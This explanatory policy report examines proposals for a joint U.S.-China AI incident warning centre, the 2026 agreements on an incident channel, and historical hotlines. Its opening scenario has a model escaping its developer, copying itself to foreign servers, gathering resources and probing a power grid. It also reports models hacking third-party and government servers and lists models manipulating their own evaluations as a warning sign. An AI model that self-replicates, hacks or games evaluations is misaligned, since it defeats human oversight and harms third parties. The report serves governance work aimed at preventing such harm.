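# A Joint U.S.-China Warning Center for AI Loss-of-Control Events, and the Limits of Joint Response Playbooks

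## What is a joint AI warning centre, and why is one proposed?

A joint AI warning centre is a proposed body in which the United States and China, alone or with other countries, would watch for AI systems escaping human control and alert both governments when one does. Its permanent staff would include experts from third countries, and the two governments would agree in advance how to respond to an alarm. No such centre exists. In September 2026 the two governments agreed on a much smaller measure, "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" (SI is the White House's abbreviation for super intelligence), as Lonergan reported in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026).

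The centre would deal with events such as an American company losing control of a model it is testing on its own machines. The model might find a flaw in the surrounding network, copy itself to rented servers in China and keep running there, using up computing power and probing an electricity company's network for more. Chinese engineers would see unfamiliar software, traffic leading back to American addresses and an intrusion into a power grid, much as they would in a deliberate American cyberattack. The company might not yet know that the model had copied itself elsewhere, and if Washington denied all involvement, Beijing would have no quick way to check. The same problem would arise if the countries were swapped.

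Parts of this scenario have already happened. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American AI companies, both disclosed that internal models had hacked third-party sites, according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). In September, while Chinese president Xi Jinping was visiting Washington, news broke that an OpenAI model had hacked into Australian government servers. Cory Alpert, in The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026), took this as the first sign that AI systems could commit hostile acts without a political decision.

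### The terms

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Misalignment is a narrower term for an AI system pursuing aims that its developers or users did not intend. The two often occur together, but if operators can still switch off a misaligned system, they have not lost control of it. People can also lose control of a system that is doing exactly what it was told, if it was told to copy itself and resist removal. The difference would hardly matter to the Chinese engineers in the example during the first hour, but it would matter a great deal later, when the two governments argued over who was to blame.

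A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Its model weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone who has them and enough hardware can run the model. A model can therefore be copied like any other file, and deleting one copy leaves the others intact. Anyone may download and run the weights of an open-weight model, so copies are already on machines in many countries without any escape, and the developer cannot recall them.

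### From a phone line to a playbook

Governments can use a range of instruments to warn each other about such events, and these differ a good deal in what they require.

A phone line is the cheapest option. It lets an official in one capital tell an official in the other within minutes that a strange AI operation was an accident, was unauthorised, or is still being investigated. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai wants a dedicated military line for this purpose, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). The line requires only a person on duty at each end with permission to answer, though that permission has been hard to get in Beijing. The person who answers also may not understand the message. Elmgren and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, point out that the existing lines between the two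 countries lack people who can judge what a technical report means. The Defense Telephone Link between the two militaries also requires 48 hours' notice before a call.

To set up a notification procedure, both sides have to agree on what counts as an incident, a template for reporting the facts and an office to handle them. Elmgren and Koh, who work at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, define an AI incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and calls for an urgent, large-scale response. The definition excludes a model that slowly gets worse at its job. Agreeing on such wording is hard. The Center for American Progress cites Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, who observes that China has many different definitions of "loss of control". A procedure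 also depends on each government hearing about accidents at its own companies, and Elmgren and Koh concede that both countries' domestic reporting systems are underdeveloped.

Definitions of this kind come from a standing dialogue, in which the same officials meet at fixed intervals whether or not anything has gone wrong. They can also review an incident together afterwards, which a phone call does not allow. The main demand on governments is to send the right people and keep sending them. When American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign-policy officials. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* cites this mismatch as a reason to agree first on who attends. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* adds that an endorsement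 by the two leaders yields "a channel rather than a process" unless each side has agencies that can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise follow-through.

With all of these instruments, one government learns only what the other chooses to tell it. A staffed warning centre would reduce that dependence, because its own people would gather signals, assess them and alert both capitals. FAS's *Global Risk* describes a precedent on paper, a memorandum in which the United States and Russia agreed to set up a joint centre for exchanging data from their missile early-warning systems. An AI centre would be looking for something less obvious than a missile launch. *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) recommends "indications and warning", an intelligence method in which analysts try to catch the early signals of a crisis. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*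 (Wagman, 2026) suggests watching for signals such as a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their own evaluations, and unusual jumps in computing use. Nearly all of this information is held in companies and data centres that both countries guard closely. A centre would need access to some of it, as well as a budget, a legal status and staff whom both sides can accept, which is why third-country experts are proposed.

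A joint playbook is a written plan of action that sets out who does what, and in which order, once a defined kind of incident is declared. It might specify who disconnects the servers and who calls the developer. It commits each government to act against its own companies and networks, possibly at a bad moment. Wagman, a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School who once chaired Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, proposes a commitment of this type for the period before an accident. Named development steps would slow or pause when agreed indicators show that a dangerous capability is approaching faster than the safeguards. The two governments could use a playbook without a centre, since each could keep a copy and declare an incident by phone. But they would then have to agree during the incident on whether it met the definition.

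Lonergan distinguishes confidence-building measures from arms control. Confidence-building measures are voluntary and non-binding, and they aim to make rivals less opaque to each other. Arms control restricts what the parties may have or do, and usually includes some means of enforcement or verification. Lonergan classes the September channel and its accompanying dialogue as confidence-building measures. A centre that only passes on warnings would also be one. A playbook with binding duties would start to become arms control, and the two governments would probably negotiate it with the suspicion they bring to arms control talks.

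### The published proposals

Think tanks and scholars have proposed several arrangements that fall just short of a joint warning centre. The oldest compared here is the AI hotline that Ruhl argued for in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (2024), published by the legal and security site Lawfare. The hotline would cover both civilian and military systems. In one of Ruhl's scenarios, China learns that a model in a third country has started to accumulate resources on the world's stock markets and is trying to get into critical infrastructure, and the two countries have minutes to act together.

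IAPS has produced two designs. Elmgren and Koh's incident channel is deliberately minimal. The AI Risk and Incident Dialogue (AIRID) is larger, with a coordinating group and specialist subgroups. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren model it on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two militaries hold regular talks about safety at sea. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, wanted five results from the September 2026 talks. The first was its "AI red phone", and another was a shared definition of a "genuine security threat" from frontier AI. The Global Compact on Extreme AI Risk comes from another think tank, the Strategic Foresight Group. Thomas Greminger, director of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, endorsed it in the centre's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026).

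| Proposal | Function | Members | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI incidents hotline (Ruhl) | Fast calls about accidents in civilian and military AI | United States and China | To use the line; under an added agreement, possibly to announce major training runs and new AI-enabled military systems |
| Incident channel (Elmgren and Koh) | Notification of technical facts about urgent incidents | United States and China, through civilian agencies; open to others later | None enforceable; regular exchanges to keep the channel in working order |
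| AIRID (Godek and Elmgren) | Shared definitions, routine information, notification procedures, review after incidents | American and Chinese officials, with industry and cybersecurity representatives | To meet regularly and work out the procedures |
| AI red phone (Center for American Progress) | Real-time contact about urgent safety concerns | United States and China | To set up the line |
| Global Compact (GCSP) | Shared definitions of extreme risk, minimum safeguards, collective response | States in general | To align with the common minimum, under a light framework instead of heavy regulation |

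None of the five includes a joint staff that watches for trouble. Elmgren and Koh mention an "AI Risk Reduction Center", but they mean an American office, with a director from the State Department and a deputy from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that tests frontier models. Only the Global Compact provides for a collective response, and only in outline.

Two other texts come closer to describing the centre's monitoring role. Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, calls the September summit a missed opportunity and criticises the model that most commentators have in mind, the Washington–Moscow hotline. Unlike most AI risk, nuclear weapons are held by a few states, in known places and under chains of command. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*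 (2025) has the United States and China, possibly with like-minded countries, start monitoring AI developments and sharing their findings in standard formats that other states could adopt later. However, the treaty treats monitoring as a first step towards banning the largest training runs, which is much more to ask for than a warning.

### The argument for acting in advance

The case for a centre, and for most of the lesser instruments too, rests on three premises:

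1. Harm from an AI system that people no longer control can cross borders, so either country may suffer from an accident in the other.
2. A government that suffers such harm may take the accident for an attack, and its reply may start a conflict that neither side wanted.
3. The procedures that would prevent this mistake take longer to work out than the crisis would last.

If all three hold, the two governments have reason to settle the procedures now, whatever else divides them.

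The first premise has the strongest support. The Australian break-in crossed a national border, and people use models from other countries every day. Yang reports that on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can access many models, Chinese models went from a small minority of the traffic in February 2026 to a majority in September, with American companies among the users. But the published accounts describe break-ins, which are less serious than a model keeping itself running on foreign servers.

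The best evidence for the second premise comes from an incident in which nobody lost control of an AI system. In the spring of 2026, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report had wrongly identified its cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst had used a chatbot to combine open sources with secret intercepts, and aircraft were already in the air when a closer review revealed the mistake. Feng (2026), in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, relayed this account from CNN in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. So an error by an AI system can bring the two militaries within hours of a clash. But a check inside the American forces caught this error, and a centre watching for runaway systems would probably not have detected it. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle,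 2026) uses the same incident to complain that the technology world prefers imaginary doomsdays to the real one in front of it. The complaint has some force against a centre with a narrow remit, but less against the premise, since a government that can misidentify a ship's cargo can also misread an intrusion into its power grid.

On the third premise, Elmgren and Koh observe that the two governments have no shared definitions or procedures for AI incidents. The experts AsiaOne quotes speak of having minutes to decide whether the other side has attacked, which is too little time to draft a definition. Even if a procedure existed, the record of U.S.-China hotlines gives some reason to doubt that officials would follow it.

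None of the premises requires trust. Wagman argues that two rivals who disagree about surveillance, censorship and military AI can still agree that neither gains from a system that copies itself and evades oversight. The Center for American Progress argues that a rogue AI that caused chaos across China could threaten the Communist Party's rule, and that the party probably expects such a system to come from an American laboratory rather than a Chinese one. Xi has publicly called for "technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems", in a speech that MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes. Elmgren and Koh note that China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. They also address an American worry that Beijing will demand concessions in return for taking part. They respond that Beijing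 has little leverage as long as both sides feel about equally exposed. This is plausible, but it makes the arrangement depend on both sides staying about equally afraid, which one bad accident could change.

The three premises justify a good notification procedure just as well as a staffed centre, and the procedure would cost far less. The case for a centre needs the further premise that messages from the government of the country where the accident happened will not be enough, because that government may not know what happened, may not tell, or may tell the truth and not be believed. The opening example illustrates the problem, because Beijing wants to know whether the intrusion was deliberate, and Elmgren and Koh expressly keep such questions of attribution out of their channel. This restriction makes the channel easier to agree on, but it leaves the Chinese engineers with a list of technical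 facts from Washington and only their own government's judgement on whether to believe them. A centre with its own data could give both governments a second assessment, provided that both had let it see enough beforehand.

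## What have the United States and China agreed so far?

The United States and China have agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up an incident channel. In September 2026, each government published its own three-sentence version of the agreement, and neither has explained how the channel would work. As far as is publicly known, the channel was not yet operating on 5 December 2026.

### Geneva, Lima and Beijing

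American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI risks in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Joe Biden, then the American president, and Xi Jinping had agreed to the talks six months earlier. The delegations were mismatched in expertise. The Americans raised Chinese misuse of AI, while the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. The two sides issued no joint text, and no second round followed.

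The change of president probably explains most of the long gap that followed, but not its beginning, because half a year had already passed without a second meeting when Donald Trump won the November 2024 election. The next talks came only in September 2026. They were the first on AI under Trump's administration, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

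Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima on 16 November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. The newsletter aisafetychina credits the Geneva talks with the result in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. The statement covers only that decision, so it does not deal with a model that escapes from a company's servers or limit how far AI may shape the information a president acts on. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing wants to extend it to other nuclear powers, including Britain, France and Russia, and to add detailed procedures for assessing and controlling the risks. Sun considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic.

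Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. China's foreign ministry then announced that the two presidents had agreed to establish an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, but gave no details of its scope. Scott Bessent, the U.S. Treasury Secretary, said the talks would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors. Before the summit, Xie Feng, the Chinese ambassador in Washington, had spoken of a "race to the top" on safety, which suggests a broader agenda. Loss of control would fit Xie's description better than Bessent's, because a model can escape without anyone stealing it or passing it on. Bessent expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks, but they took four months to begin.

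Chinese scholars had meanwhile published their own proposals for the dialogue. aisafetychina collected several of them and cautioned that they are not government policy. Xiao Qian, also of Tsinghua, called a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic and preferred narrow work on shared terms, safety tests, joint exercises and communication about incidents. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University listed incident reporting and early warning as areas for cooperation, but warned that China would not join risk assessment frameworks that the United States had defined alone. Cai also wanted any arrangement to include developing countries. Incident notification is a natural first step under both proposals. Cai's conditions would matter more if the two countries tried to build a centre, because someone would have to choose the standards its staff use to assess models.

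### The alert proposal and the Washington summit

On 20 September 2026, four days before Xi was due at the White House, Bessent and the U.S. trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang at JPMorgan's headquarters in New York. Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). He presented this as a way of communicating, not as a treaty. Greer said that export controls on AI chips were not part of the discussion.

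China did not publicly respond to the American proposal. Li called the talks "not bad" and confirmed that AI had come up. The state news agency Xinhua listed AI among the subjects discussed but did not mention the proposal. According to Stanciuc, the newspaper Nikkei had reported earlier in the month that the Americans also planned to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats. Neither government included such sharing in the results it published that week.

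On 24 September China's commerce ministry described the New York meeting as the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). This explains why both governments referred to a "next" exchange in the texts they released soon afterwards, even though those texts were announcing the dialogue. It also means that trade officials were now handling the AI talks. The trade consultations had reached their eighth round, so these officials were used to meeting, unlike the Geneva delegations. But all four of the officials named above deal with finance or trade, and they also had tariffs and farm exports to settle. If the trade talks broke down, the AI dialogue might well stop too. The foreign ministry had announced the dialogue in May, but the commerce ministry reported its first session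 in September, so an outsider could not tell which Chinese ministry would receive an American alert.

Trump lowered expectations on the morning of the summit. "I want to leave it exactly where it is," he said of super intelligence, his preferred name for AI, adding that this was China's position as well (Bloomberg, relayed in Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* on 25 September that the leaders had finished without a formal AI agreement. The White House published its fact sheet late that night, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Chinese State Council, the country's cabinet, followed on 26 September. Trump's remark is compatible with the agreement because neither the dialogue nor the channel restricts what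 an AI company may do.

### The two September texts

The White House published the American passage on AI in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese list of results, in which AI is seventh of eight. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two passages one after the other, and they match almost sentence for sentence.

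| Subject | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Creation of the dialogue | "established the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "agree on the establishment of the China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
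| Channel | "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "agree to establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The most visible difference is the name of the technology. According to the White House, both leaders agreed to call it super intelligence, but the Chinese list has only "AI". Xinhua's Chinese-language report on the November meeting in Shenzhen, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets U.S. President Trump"; Yang and Wang, 2026), uses the Chinese for "super intelligence" when reporting Trump's words and the usual term for AI when reporting Xi's.

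If "SI" is just a new label for AI, as ChinaTechNews takes it to be, the difference is harmless. But the American passage also allows officials to later reserve the term for the most capable systems, which is what most people in the field mean by superintelligence. In that case, the chatbot error that nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship in the spring of 2026 would be an AI incident to China but not an SI incident to the United States.

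The difference between "by" and "in" is smaller. A meeting in October would have satisfied the American wording but not the Chinese, and a meeting in December would satisfy neither. The verbs in the first row also differ a little. The Americans treated the dialogue as already existing, while the Chinese treated it as something the two sides were agreeing to create. Both governments, however, promised to establish the channel, and neither claimed to have done so.

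The gaps the two texts share matter more than these differences. Neither government named an agency, city or official to host the dialogue or run its end of the channel, and neither set a date for opening the channel. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, pointed out that the White House had not defined an incident, and the Chinese text has no definition either. Berkowitz added that it was unclear what kinds of notification each side would give. Two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still found no public statement on who would operate the channel or what either government should do after an alert.

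The September agreement also creates no duty to report. It provides for a channel, but a government that kept quiet about an accident at one of its own companies would not breach it. This is weaker than what Bessent had proposed five days before the White House published the agreement. His proposal had each government notifying the other, and the phrase "national security" set a rough threshold. The agreed text contains neither. The negotiators may have meant to add a threshold and a duty later, or they may have found that a channel with no conditions was all both sides would sign in the week of a summit.

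The Chinese list also includes a promise by the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". Xinhua reports this promise separately from the eight numbered results and does not mention AI in describing it. An AI system that broke into a military network could fall under both the memorandum and the AI channel, and the two governments have not said which would apply.

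American officials also set a limit on where the dialogue could lead. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme of control" for AI. Stan quotes both remarks and notes that the United States has also asked the G20, the group of large economies, not to govern AI.

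### Shenzhen, 19 November 2026

Bessent described the American plans in a speech in New York on 10 November. The two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command of the technology. They would also establish a direct channel so that either country could promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its models, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). This is more detail than the September texts contain, and the phrase "its models" implies that the country where a model was developed would give the warning. But this was one government's account of what it expected, and EconoTimes observed that China's public summary did not list the same areas of work.

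Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. According to the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called on both countries to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for their overall relationship. In the longer Chinese-language version by Yang and Wang, Trump names super intelligence, agriculture and energy as fields for closer cooperation. Neither version mentions the incident channel, the dialogue or the military use of AI.

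On 20 November, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to a Reuters report carried in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He added that SI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", which is a narrower limit. A ship's defences that fire automatically on incoming missiles would break a rule about any military decision, but perhaps not one about major actions. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted at the end of November that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

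Xi may have agreed to exactly what Bessent described, and Chinese officials may have chosen not to publish it. Xi's remark about human control is consistent with such an agreement. However, the 2024 nuclear statement appeared in both governments' accounts, while the report of this agreement comes from an American official's interview. The agreement is also only indirectly related to loss of control. It covers how armed forces deliberately use AI, so it would not help detect or stop a runaway model. But if both militaries kept to it, a person would have to approve any major response to a cyberattack and could first ask whether the attack was an accident.

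The "minimum guardrails" reported in some headlines have even less substance. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) summarises the NBC interview in which Trump used the phrase. Trump said that he and Xi shared a strong interest in super intelligence and thought it good to have at least minimum guardrails, but that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant. The same day, he said that he opposed strong regulation of the technology and would not allow it. Because neither leader has defined the guardrails, they cannot bind either of them. The phrase adds nothing to the September agreement beyond a sign that Trump had become less hostile to the word "guardrails" since the Washington summit.

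### The position in early December

On 17 November, the governments had still not announced a date for the next session of the dialogue, according to EconoTimes. No public report since then shows that it met in November or that the channel has opened, though officials may have talked in private. Either government could also count the Shenzhen meeting as the promised exchange, because the two presidents discussed AI there and the September texts do not specify who has to take part. Bessent had encouraged this view by saying beforehand that the meeting would advance the dialogue, as ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. But a conversation between presidents does not produce a list of contacts or a definition of an incident.

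The next opportunity for progress on the channel is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026. Judging by the Reuters report in AsiaOne, tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce seem likely to take up much of that meeting. Since the United States does not want the G20 to govern AI, any progress would probably come from the meeting between the two delegations. The action plan agreed in Shenzhen would be an obvious place to record the channel's opening date and the responsible agencies, but neither government has said the plan will cover AI.

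### How far this is from a staffed centre

The two governments have promised a communication line between themselves and held one session on AI as part of a round of trade talks. They have not agreed on anything a warning centre would need, such as staff, a budget or access to company data. Even the deliberately small incident channel that Elmgren and Koh designed at IAPS goes further, because their design defines an incident. EconoTimes reports that Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, also criticised the lack of shared criteria for giving notice.

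The official positions also make some parts of a centre harder to agree on than others. Kratsios's objection to global governance would probably apply to giving third-country experts a say in when to raise the alarm, and certainly to a centre that could give orders to American companies. It might not apply to a small office staffed only by Americans and Chinese, with no power except to pass on technical facts. The published texts provide no basis for a joint playbook, because the two governments have not agreed on what either should do once a message arrives.

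The most useful item for a future centre is the exchange of testing methods that Bessent raised in his November speech. Staff from the two countries would struggle to agree that a model was dangerous if their governments tested for danger differently, and officials can compare methods without handing over model weights or company secrets. According to EconoTimes, Brookings fellow Kyle Chan thinks cooperation might begin with limited technical exchanges like this, but warns that distrust between the governments could hold it back. So far, only the United States has put such an exchange on its public agenda.

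## What did earlier hotlines and warning centres achieve?

The United States and Russia have run a pair of linked message centres since 1987, and messages kept passing between them after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The lines between the United States and China have a much poorer record, because Chinese officials have usually declined to answer them in a crisis. American and Russian officers have staffed a warning centre together only once, for a few weeks around New Year 2000, and the permanent centre planned for Moscow never opened.

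Later hotlines copied the link that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. Until then, Ruhl recounts, the Soviet embassy in Washington had relied on a telegraph runner and could only hope that he would not stop on the way. The new line carried text, which gave leaders time to read a message before answering it. Freeman and McFarland report in *Seatbelts for Speeders* (2026) that the two governments used it dozens of times.

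### The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

In 1983 a working group led by US senators Sam Nunn and John Warner proposed centres that would keep a 24-hour watch for events that might lead to a nuclear incident and host talks on nuclear doctrine. The agreement the United States and the Soviet Union signed in September 1987 was much narrower. Each country set up a Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, the Americans in the State Department and the Soviets in the defence ministry. The centres' only task was to send each other the notifications that other agreements required. CIA reports from the negotiations, cited in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023), show that the Soviet side insisted on a purely nuclear remit.

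Technical staff at the American centre work around the clock. They translate incoming messages immediately, pass them to the relevant agencies and test the line every two hours by contacting staff at the other end. The centre exchanged 1,800 messages with the Soviet Union in its first year. Under New START, the last treaty to limit U.S. and Russian strategic weapons, the two sides exchanged more than 25,000. Because they agreed the message formats in advance, a duty officer can send a notification without first reaching a minister by phone.

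The line can also carry messages that no treaty requires. On 11 September 2001, American forces went on high alert while the Pentagon's link to the Russian military was down. Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, used the centre to tell Moscow that the alert was "not directed at Russia". Gottemoeller and Zhukov contrast this with a scare in 1995. Norwegian scientists had told the Russian foreign ministry about a research rocket, but the notice never reached the officers who ran the early-warning system. President Boris Yeltsin and his commanders spent several minutes considering whether to activate their nuclear briefcases. Nobody has established why the notice didn't reach the officers, but it probably would have if it had gone through the Russian centre, which handled such messages every day.

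The war in Ukraine tested the centres for longer. In 2022 the United States sent 1,182 New START notifications and received 891, about as many as in earlier years. Russia suspended the treaty in February 2023 and it expired three years later, ending the largest source of routine traffic between the two centres. Missile launch notices fall under a separate 1988 agreement, and Maloney (2024) reports in *Pursuing A Missile Pre-Launch Notification Agreement with China* that Russia promised to keep sending them. Gottemoeller and Zhukov believe the centres have reduced the risk of accidental escalation but concede that there is little public evidence of cause and effect.

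Cyber incidents are the closest thing to AI incidents that the centres handle. The two countries began exchanging cyber notifications in 2013, but from 2017 to 2022 the American centre logged only 26, even counting those exchanged with other members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. Arms treaties require messages about routine changes to the arsenals, whereas a cyber notification depends on an official deciding that an intrusion is worth reporting to a rival. An AI notification would depend on the same decision. An AI channel reserved for emergencies might therefore go unused for months, leaving its staff with little practice when a real alarm came. The regular exchanges in Elmgren and Koh's design are meant to prevent this, but someone would have to decide what they contain.

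### The joint crew in Colorado

In 1999 American and Russian officials worried that the date change at the end of the year would confuse the computers behind their early-warning systems. They feared that a faulty sensor would report an attack, leaving six to ten minutes to decide whether to retaliate, not that missiles would launch themselves. They agreed to watch for launches together at the Center for Year 2000 Strategic Stability, at Peterson Air Force Base in Colorado Springs. The talks had broken down that spring when NATO bombed Serbia, a Russian ally, but the centre still opened in time.

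Each shift had three American officers, three Russian officers and two American military translators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Russia Watch Skies, Side by Side* (2000). Their data came from NORAD, the American and Canadian command that tracks missiles. If a launch appeared, the officers would discuss it and report to Moscow on a dedicated phone line. They could share seven facts: the time of liftoff, the starting point, the direction, the time and place of impact, the type of booster, and whether there was one missile or several. Russia refused to contribute any of its electronic warning data. Some analysts thought it wanted to hide how far its system had decayed since the Soviet Union broke up.

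The Jamestown Foundation's *Joint Russian-U.S. Military Effort Reflects Ongoing Tensions* records that nineteen Russian officers took part over the New Year despite a bitter dispute about Russia's war in Chechnya. Using the centre's equipment, the crews detected three Scud missiles that Russia had fired into Chechnya. The joint operation covered only launches of 500 kilometres or more, and the Scuds flew much less than that, so the Russian officers did not have to explain their own army's attack to the Americans beside them. The date change passed without a nuclear scare, so the operation did not show how the crews would have handled one.

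The Colorado centre shows that officers from two rival countries can work in the same room and follow a shared procedure at short notice. It had advantages an AI centre would lack, including a known date when the danger would arise, a planned end a few weeks later and a host that already owned all the necessary sensors. It was also lopsided, since the Russians viewed American data in an American building. An AI centre in either country would have the same problem if only the host supplied information.

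### The Moscow centre that never opened

The Colorado centre was meant as a trial run for a permanent one. Clinton and Yeltsin had announced the plan in September 1998, and Clinton and Vladimir Putin signed the agreement in Moscow on 4 June 2000. The permanent centre, called the Joint Data Exchange Center, would occupy a renovated schoolhouse north of the city, cost $7 million and be ready by June 2001, according to Nextgov's *U.S., Russia launch joint missile-warning center* (2000).

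The *Russia-United States Memorandum of Agreement on Establishment of a Joint Center* (2000), printed in the Public Papers of the Presidents, is the most detailed official plan for a bilateral warning centre discussed here. Each country would appoint a head, and the two heads would run the centre together with equal rights. Both countries would supply processed data on launches, in near real time if possible, without revealing which satellite or radar it came from. The staff would also help to resolve "ambiguous situations". Neither government could pass the other's information to a third country without written consent.

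But the negotiators had put off the question of taxes and customs duties until the design was ready, and had agreed that construction could not begin until a further agreement on liability for damage was in force. In 2001 Fox News reported that Russia was insisting that the United States pay tax on the equipment it brought in and accept liability for the building work. American officials feared setting a precedent for projects elsewhere. The project also lost momentum when George W. Bush replaced Clinton and reviewed policy towards Moscow.

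In 2008, American and Russian legal experts were still negotiating liability for damage at the centre. A leaked State Department cable, *June 25, 2008 U.S.-Russia Joint Data Exchange Center (JDEC) Legal Experts Meeting* (2008), describes a day of their talks in Moscow. When the Russians asked what kind of damage the Americans meant, the Americans gave the examples of a drunken visitor wrecking the computers and an accident in the car park. The Russian experts provisionally agreed that the two governments would not sue each other, but they would not extend this protection to American contractors because they did not think they could justify it to the Russian parliament. The memorandum expired after ten years. Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev discussed a new centre in June 2010, but no agreement followed, according to Wilkening's *Cooperating With Russia on Missile Defense*.

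Liability and tax were obstacles, but they probably do not explain the whole failure. If both presidents had badly wanted the building, a dispute over car-park accidents would hardly have delayed it for ten years. The two governments were also quarrelling over American missile defences for most of that time. Fox News also reported a more basic objection from Geoffrey Forden of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He argued that Russian officers would not rely on information from the United States in a period of tension, and that Washington should help Russia repair its own warning system instead.

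Anyone planning an AI centre can avoid the first kind of failure by settling tax, immunity and liability before signing, or by using a building whose legal status is already clear. Liability would be harder to settle than it was in Moscow, because an AI centre might hold commercial secrets whose loss would cost a company far more than a broken computer would. Forden's objection is harder to answer than these legal problems. It suggests that each government needs a way to check the centre's data for itself.

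### The leaders' hotline and the defence link

The United States and China agreed in April 1998 to set up a direct line between their leaders, and it opened during a visit by President Clinton, according to the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements*. Little is public about its everyday use, but two early crises went badly. In May 1999 American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and President Jiang Zemin refused to take Clinton's call for several days. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 reconnaissance plane, which had to land on the Chinese island of Hainan.

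Accounts differ on how long U.S. calls to China went unanswered in 2001 and whether the leaders' line was used. Elmgren and Koh write that calls on the line went unanswered. Pacific Forum (2022) says that the line was not used and that Chinese officials answered no calls of any kind for 24 hours. Freeman and McFarland report a 12-hour delay in answering the American ambassador's call to the foreign ministry. Even 12 hours would be a long delay if an AI model were copying itself from server to server.

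The two defence ministries added their own line, the Defense Telephone Link, in 2008. *Gates Tests Phone Connection with China* (Baker, 2008) reported that Robert Gates, the American defence secretary, made the first call that April and congratulated the Chinese minister on his recent promotion. To use the link, one side asks in writing for a call between named officials, and the two sides then arrange a time. Elmgren and Koh's figure of 48 hours' notice applies only to ordinary calls. The Department of Defense's *Military Crisis Notification Mechanism for Use of the Defense Telephone Link* (2015), an annex agreed with China, allows either side to request a call in a crisis "without advance notice". The other side should reply within 24 hours and may offer a different officer if the one requested is unavailable. Because the mechanism is voluntary, it may also decline the call.

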